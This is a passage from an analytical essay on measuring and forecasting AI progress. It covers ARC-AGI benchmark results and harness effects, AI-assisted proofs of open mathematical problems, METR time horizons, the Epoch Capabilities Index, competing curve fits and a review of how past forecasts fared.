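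*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the contest scored 24%, at about $0.20 a puzzle. The defining method that year was the refinement loop, in which a system writes a program that might express the puzzle's rule, runs it on the example pairs, finds the errors in the output, and revises the program. The search starts afresh for each puzzle, but it is still optimisation, because the system revises the program to reduce its error on the example pairs.

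A year later, four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Their programs had to run offline, so they couldn't use the largest commercial models. One of those models, GPT-5.6, had already passed 90% on both versions by July, at a cost per task that *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) calls negligible.

Some of this came from training aimed at the test. In a February 2026 post, quoted in the Hacker News discussion around intenex's comment, Chollet wrote that big laboratories had directly targeted version 2. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems than they seem, because the type of puzzle was no longer new to the models, even though each individual puzzle was.

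Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver for these puzzles that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13% of the public version 2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. These results give some support to people who want a different kind of system, though large networks have since scored three times as high.

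### Version 3: learning a game without instructions

Version 3 replaces the grids with turn-based games. A system has to find out what its moves do, work out the goal, and then reach it, all without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games. The baseline for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for a level is

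min(1, (human moves / AI moves)²)

A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline player scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize planned to stop a run at five times the baseline player's move count, where a solved level would still earn 4%. The best model at launch scored 0.37%, so the models failed almost every level rather than solving them slowly.

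The squaring also makes later progress look more sudden, much as exact-match scoring did for arithmetic. A system that solved every level would score 6% if it used four times as many moves as a human, 25% if it used twice as many, and 63% if it used 1.26 times as many.

Scores still rose quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in spring 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the new model, 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 and 99.9% at $18,817.

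The two results differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although GPT-5.6 had used the standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large jump for two months.

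Harnesses can also hide a lack of general ability. With a harness that Duke University researchers wrote by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's adapter instead uses general features that any developer can call. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar gain for GPT-5.6, which reached 38.3% according to The Decoder. The early failure was therefore partly due to models losing track of their earlier reasoning, which developers could fix without training a new model.

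Astra needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels, though the median player is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. It wrote down the rules of a game in a compact shorthand, which it used to keep track of the game and plan its moves. The sceptic Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he objects that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works.

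That secrecy makes it hard to say what caused the jump. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as the model it replaced, so it may be larger. OpenAI may also have changed its training methods or trained on similar games, which had been public for months. Version 3 lasted about five months, while Chollet had expected it to last about a year, or less if laboratories targeted it.

Scale can't be the whole explanation, because small systems also improved. The ARC Prize contest leader in June was a small open model that played each game by writing and running code. The winning entry in December scored 72.56%.

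A high score on the first two versions didn't guarantee a high score on version 3. On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on version 1, and they scored 82% and 84% on version 2. On version 3, they scored 2.6% and 72%. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, and differences in harness may account for part of the gap.

When version 3 came out, Chollet said that rapid gains on it would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for general intelligence, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed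 rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Other measures of Astra differ on how much it improved overall. The research group Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 tests, ranked it clearly first, but the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as GPT-5.6. Its results improved on long pieces of office work but fell by about as much on a test weighted by economic value. A model's score on unfamiliar games can evidently rise eightfold with little change in its other results.

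The three versions give little support to the idea that larger models trained on more text will generalise by themselves. They also count against Chollet's comparison of deep learning to a lookup table, since a lookup table wouldn't need fewer moves in a game it had never stored. Most of the gains came from changes in method, which no scaling law predicted, and the gains came faster with each version.

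Scores on the day a new version comes out would be more informative than scores a year later. First-day scores were close to zero for both new versions, which sceptics can cite as evidence that skill at the old one was narrow. But ARC Prize designs each version around what current systems can't do, which partly explains the low scores. If someone wrote new games without checking what AI fails at, and models matched people on the first day, the lookup-table account would be very hard to defend. If models again scored near zero on such games and caught up only after laboratories had seen them, extrapolators would have to accept that much of the progress came from preparing for the test.

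### Open problems in mathematics

An open problem has no known solution, so developers can't train a model on one. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and its system took an average of three hours of computing per solution, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. Three results from that autumn bear most directly on whether AI can make discoveries.

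AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns problems with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The task is to decide whether any set of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods were known, but the hypothesis held that the time must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. The disproof means that for any such δ, however small, a faster method exists. (The time could still grow faster than any fixed power of n, as 2^√n does, so this doesn't settle the P versus NP problem.)

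Most computer scientists had believed the hypothesis, and many of their theorems assumed it. A system that only reproduced the opinions in its training text would have generated arguments for the hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the number of primes below any limit stays close to mathematicians' estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with the company's model Claude over about six weeks.

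The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that specialists confirmed within a day that the files stated the original hypothesis and relied on no unproven assumptions, and that several independent programs verified the reasoning. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

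*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on 4 December. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean.

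These results refute the claim that such systems can only recall what they have read. The weaker claim that they only recombine existing ideas has some support. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, thought OpenAI's earlier proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a partial version of the problem, used many things that people had toyed with but had never managed to put together. But the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

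It is unclear how damaging the weaker claim would be, because people also make discoveries by combining known ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that the Riemann hypothesis was prized partly because solving it would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that standard, finding the right combination of known ideas would count as the hard part.

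Alpöge's role is a better reason for caution. In the account Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the problem. Claude then found much of the rest and far outpaced him near the end. This is strong evidence that an AI system can contribute original mathematics, but weaker evidence that it would have chosen this route on its own. OpenAI's 90 solutions partly address this doubt, since three hours of computing per problem leaves a mathematician less opportunity to steer.

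### When a computer can check the answer

A defender of the different-problem view can still reply that mathematics is a special case:

1. A computer can check a proof automatically and at little cost.
2. Developers can therefore train a system on millions of attempts, rewarding those that pass, and let it make many more attempts at a new problem.
3. This turns discovery back into optimisation, with a clear measure of success.
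4. Most of what people call intelligence has no such measure, so success in mathematics may not carry over.

The first three steps seem largely right, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, accepts something similar. He wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes AI research itself. *Understanding AI* leaves open the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

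However, a system needs more than a checker to find a proof. A 40-step proof with ten plausible choices at each step has 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads anywhere useful. A system that succeeds within hours or weeks must be good at picking promising steps, and it must have learned to do this from other problems.

Sceptics once argued that optimisation could not produce discoveries at all. This reply commits them to the much weaker claim that it can't do so where checking is difficult. That claim is about the supply of training signals rather than the nature of intelligence.

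In mathematics, the hardest evidence for a sceptic to dismiss would be a new concept or question from an AI system that mathematicians adopted because it helped them in other work. No checker gives a score for that. If AI kept proving other people's conjectures for years without producing such ideas, extrapolators would have to explain why. It may take some time to establish whether the autumn's proofs contain such ideas. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

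### Paid work with no answer key

The Remote Labor Index tests work that a computer can't easily check. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

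A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that progress depends on automatic checking. Developers can pay people to judge work, or train a model to imitate those judgements, so whether work can be checked depends partly on cost. This feedback is noisier and more expensive than Lean's, which may be why the scores are lower.

Astra nearly cleared version 3 of ARC but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects to a professional standard, which should temper the claims of both sides. Learning an unfamiliar game in few moves is therefore not the main ability that paid work requires, or at least not the only one. This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of AI as a "strange intelligence" with very uneven abilities.

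The index's freelance projects are hard to check, but many resemble work in the training data, and ARC's unfamiliar problems have definite answers. Neither test therefore covers problems that are both unfamiliar and hard to judge, such as planning the first campaign for a new kind of product or choosing a research direction in a young field. If AI did as well as professionals at a broad range of such work, judged by clients who didn't know who had done it, there would be little left for the different-problem view to explain. If scores on the index stopped well short of 100% through several generations of models while scores in mathematics kept rising, the view would have strong support.

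### Learning from little experience

ARC puzzles test whether a system can learn a rule from a few examples, but they don't account for most of the system's prior experience. Version 3's score doesn't count training data or the reasoning between moves. People in the tests attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. Astra could match people's move counts only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

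Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by this earlier experience, so by that measure Astra's result overstates its intelligence. How much this matters depends on the forecast. A company can train a model once and use it on millions of tasks, so inefficient training may add little to the cost of each task. Inefficiency matters much more where there isn't enough data.

Robotics is the clearest case. A robot can't try a million ways of loading a dishwasher without breaking dishes, and simulations leave out much of what happens when a robot touches something. In ARC's games, by contrast, a move always has the same effect in the same situation. The game results are consistent with LeCun's point that no robot can yet match a ten-year-old.

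Cognizant's small network shows the opposite trade-off. It needed only ARC data and a few hours, but it can't do anything else. The relevant test of Chollet's argument is whether one system can learn many unrelated skills, including physical ones, from about as much practice as a person needs.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Nobody outside a laboratory knows what was in its training data, which is a problem for all these tests. A researcher could avoid this by training a model only on text from before a chosen date and asking it about later discoveries. Suppose the text ends in 1904. It would include the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and the equations Hendrik Lorentz proposed to explain it. The researcher could describe those results and see whether the model concluded, as Einstein did in 1905, that time passes at different rates for different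 observers.

The recent proofs already have this form, with the present as the cut-off date. No model could have read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025. A historical version adds a set of known answers of varying difficulty. Researchers could train a series of increasingly large models on the same old text and count how many later discoveries each one reached. If the count rose smoothly with scale, this would be the most direct evidence possible for extrapolation. If it stayed at zero while the loss kept falling, it would be equally direct evidence that predicting text doesn't lead to discovery.

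Such an experiment would be easy to get wrong. A modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and so could a question phrased with hindsight. Many discoveries needed new measurements, so a model couldn't have reached them by reasoning alone. Old text is also scarce, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from. A success despite that limit would be very hard for a sceptic to explain away.

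## Trends across released models and the record of forecasts

Forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability requires a measure that covers many models over several years. Most tests don't stay useful that long because, like the first two versions of ARC, they begin too hard for every model and end too easy to separate the best ones. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index last longer, and most forecasts that extend a trend in ability now rely on them. Both compare models that different developers trained in different ways.

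### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives models a large set of software and research tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

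METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, so the fitted horizon doubles at regular intervals. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and METR (2026) compares the doubling times before and after the change.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
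|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR kept its earlier estimates for the oldest models. A forecaster who starts the trend line in 2024 predicts nearly five times as much growth over the next year as one who uses the same data but starts the line in 2019.

The horizons are uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

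An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, which raises the line without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by timing stronger people on the harder tasks, but outsiders can't check this.

Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

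The leading models crossed the easier part of the scale in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in their time horizons in those years may have come from the scale itself. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. The later growth was on the harder part of the scale and did not come from the scale itself. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three and a half months since o1.

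In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are nothing like real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace a person for 12 hours, but they don't explain why the horizon keeps doubling.

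METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

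### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need human times. It combines results from many benchmarks by estimating the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out this kind of calculation for a mathematics index on the same scale:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the results at once. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 73% of the time and one with an ability of 2 succeeds 88% of the time. If *b* is 4 instead, they succeed 5% and 12% of the time. Two models can be compared even if they took different exams, as long as other models' results link those exams.

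Epoch AI fixes the scale of its capabilities index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Celsius temperatures, only differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the 20 points between the two models would correspond to four doublings, or a factor of 16.

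Such an index can summarise scores without showing that intelligence is a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to it because a different choice of benchmarks would produce different ability estimates.

### One trend or two recipes

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another used one line for reasoning models such as o3 and a second for the rest, and a third could break once at a date chosen from the data. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

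To test the curves as a forecaster would use them, the researchers fitted each one to the data up to some date, measured its error over the next six months, added one more observation, and repeated. On three of the four measures, they found strong evidence of a speed-up, and the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish exactly how fast progress is now.

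WeirdML showed no speed-up. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a speed-up hard to detect.

The two lines look more like the results of two recipes than like one trend. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so a forecaster working a month earlier had no reasoning models to fit and could not have drawn the second line. Suppose the old line rose by 10 points a year, and the new one started 5 points higher and rose by 25. After a year, a forecast from the old line would be 20 points too low, which by the rule of thumb above means underestimating the 80% horizon by a factor of 16.

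In reply to the single-basin objection, Astral Codex Ten expected progress under a new paradigm to resume at about the old rate. If that were a general rule, one straight line should have fitted best in every case, but it did so only for WeirdML. Progress continued under the new paradigm, though at a different rate.

Epoch AI warns that the split does not isolate a single cause. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and spent more computing power on each answer. The fitted lines cannot show why the second one is steep, but the reason affects how long the trend will last. If laboratories were expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, the line will flatten once that training takes up most of the budget. If models learned a better way to use any amount of computing power, the steep trend could last much longer.

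The trend may already have a third segment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that, on Anthropic's own version of ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that the speedup did not come from expanding training compute faster, and attributes most of it to AI systems helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. Only the unreleased models show a steeper slope, and outsiders can't test them.

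### The S-curve that turned too early

Epoch AI's study compared steady progress with faster progress but hardly tested for a plateau, because none of its eight candidates was an S-curve. Two months earlier, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) had argued for an S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* METR had considered an S-curve and reported that its turning point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

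This kind of curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. Near that point, METR's time horizons were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

The two groups disagreed partly because they measured error differently. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a forecast that is 10% off counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. A forecast of 2 minutes for a model with a true horizon of 5 adds 9 to their total, while missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% adds 289. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and over a few months almost any curve looks nearly straight. Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair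 and that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it.

They also proposed a model with a mechanism behind it:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base-model ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve. The base-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. Because the abilities multiply, a new one can keep the total growing while an old one levels off.

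Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version, in which several S-curves level off one after another. With three curves, the total first grows by a factor of about 20 per unit of time, then by 7.4 once the first curve has levelled off, then by 2.7, and then stops growing. The growth rate falls in steps, and a forecaster could mistake any step for a lasting exponential. METR's doubling times, however, have been getting shorter. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which assumes that every technology is growing from the start, because reasoning was introduced later.

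The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the S-curve paper came out, and considers the paper immediately debunked. That conclusion was slightly premature, because METR's 12-hour time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours and used an enlarged task set, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the curve's implied ceiling by 55% gives just over five hours, at the very bottom of that interval. Later models strengthened the case against the curve. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although METR called measurements at that length noisy.

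A week before publication, METR had already listed Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, at 289 minutes on the old tasks. That estimate was well above the implied ceiling, though its interval was wide enough to include the ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss, because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. After the turning point, the reasoning factor can't double again, so apart from any growth left in the base model, the total should soon fall behind a horizon that doubles every four months. METR's November finding of continued exponential growth counts against this, though only a few months of data can distinguish the two forecasts. Ge and colleagues said that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are and that another breakthrough would keep the trend going, and that part of their argument still stands.

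### How long should a trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that every exponential flattens eventually, but says that people are bad at guessing when. United Nations forecasters kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to stop. Trends do end, as the rise in the airspeed record did after three or four generations of engine. The record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since.

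When nobody understands a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He applied the same rule to the transformer in his essay on new paradigms. Most people date the scaling era from 2019, so by this rule it should last about seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

The justification for the rule assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life. We then have a 50% chance of being in its first half, with more time ahead than behind, so the trend's current age is the median of its remaining life. The usual formula for the chance that a trend of age t lasts another s years is t/(t + s). A 7-year-old trend therefore has a 78% chance of lasting another 2 years, which leaves Alexander's 22% chance that it ends.

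Alexander also states the rule as an average, which is a different claim. Under t/(t + s), the average remaining life is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. The square, (t/(t + s))², is the simplest similar formula that makes the average equal to the age. It gives a 40% chance of the trend ending within two years and a median remaining life of only 2.9 years.

The choice of starting date matters even more. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's evidence suggests this was around September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which makes the present trend a little over two years old in December 2026. The chance of another change within two years is then 47%. If the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic marks a new trend, the count starts in October 2025 and the chance rises to 63%. The change could be a speed-up or a slowdown. Just before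 o1-preview was released, the older trend was about five and a half years old, and under the rule it had a 92% chance of lasting another six months unchanged, but progress sped up almost immediately.

The rule predicts that a trend will continue for as long as it has already lasted. For a trend that lasts exactly 40 years, it predicts 10 more years in year 10, when 30 remain. In year 30 it predicts 30 more, when 10 remain, and in year 39 it predicts 39 more, when one remains. It underestimates the remaining time in the first half and overestimates it in the second, and the overestimate is largest just before the end. The rule is still useful against a claim, made without a model of the process, that a curve will flatten this year, but it gives almost no support to a forecast that the curve will continue until a particular date.

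Alexander would prefer a forecast based on what drives the trend, and for AI much of that is spending.

### The price of each gain

The trend in AI ability over time depends on how much ability a given amount of computing power produces and how fast that amount grows. Toby Ord's essay on poor scaling, published by Forethought, defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By that definition, each 10% gain in accuracy requires 6.7 times as much compute in OpenAI's 2020 fit. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before.

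Ord estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a 70-fold increase takes about three years. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the same increase would take about six. The scaling law would still be just as accurate, but every trend plotted against time would flatten. Ord thinks better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step, but that the amount still multiplies from one step to the next.

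Ord doesn't conclude that progress must stop, because developers had room to spend much more and the financial return may grow much faster than the technical scores. He also takes the inefficiency as a sign that a better method exists, since people learn from far less data.

Some experts think scaling is nearing its limits. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) asks a panel to assess the field every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the November 2026 findings of the 12-member panel, which includes Norvig and Hooker. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

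This forecast is that the recipe will change, not that progress will slow. Progress sped up when the recipe last changed. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

The shortage of data affects some abilities more than others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own training problems in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Other fields lack that supply. A shortage would therefore widen the gap METR found between tasks a computer can score and tasks that need judgement.

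The futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding AI researchers won't remove these limits. Naam measures diminishing returns with an exponent, as in a scaling law. Naam reports that OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, which implies an exponent of about 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the output takes 1,024 times the input. But experiments also need chips and people's attention, so tokens alone may not have been the bottleneck, and counting experiments doesn't measure their quality.

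In an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This estimate counts against runaway growth, but the ordinary trend could continue without that loop. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Naam reads their work as showing that extra spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, guesses that AI assistance explains about 80% of the acceleration at the company. Anthropic had METR redact much of the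 evidence, so it is hard for outsiders to determine how much AI assistance contributed.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

Naam's other objection is that AI's time horizons are much longer on benchmarks than in real research. On internal tasks, Naam finds that models succeed 80% of the time only on work that takes a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons estimated from ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

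OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates by task length, which show where the slow growth comes from. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the two figures for each month gives a rough horizon at each level of success.

| Level of success | March 2026 | October 2026 |
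|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, but at 80% it hardly changed. Each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, although the October figure happens to match Naam's. Still, both sides could be right about the same models, which got much better at completing long tasks some of the time but remained unreliable on short ones.

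The slope of a trend can therefore depend on the success rate required as well as on the kind of task. A company can use a system that succeeds half the time if it checks every result, but to stop checking it needs reliability far above 80%. The 50% horizon is a poor guide to when systems will reach that level.

### How the forecasts turned out

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, and had argued in March 2025 that general intelligence might arrive by 2030. He made most of his formal forecasts in a panel survey that also included experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

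| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
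| OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They were off by 28 years on a question in their own field. Todd's forecast was also poor. He gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Many of the arguments that intelligence is a different problem rely on the same gap.

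Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what these leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

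Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue by the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. He and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So people underestimated what models could do much more than they underestimated how soon models would change the economy.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought in percentage points. On the scale Epoch AI uses, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%, and over three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more next year will forecast far too low until the test is half solved, and too high near the end.

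### What a good record says about mechanism

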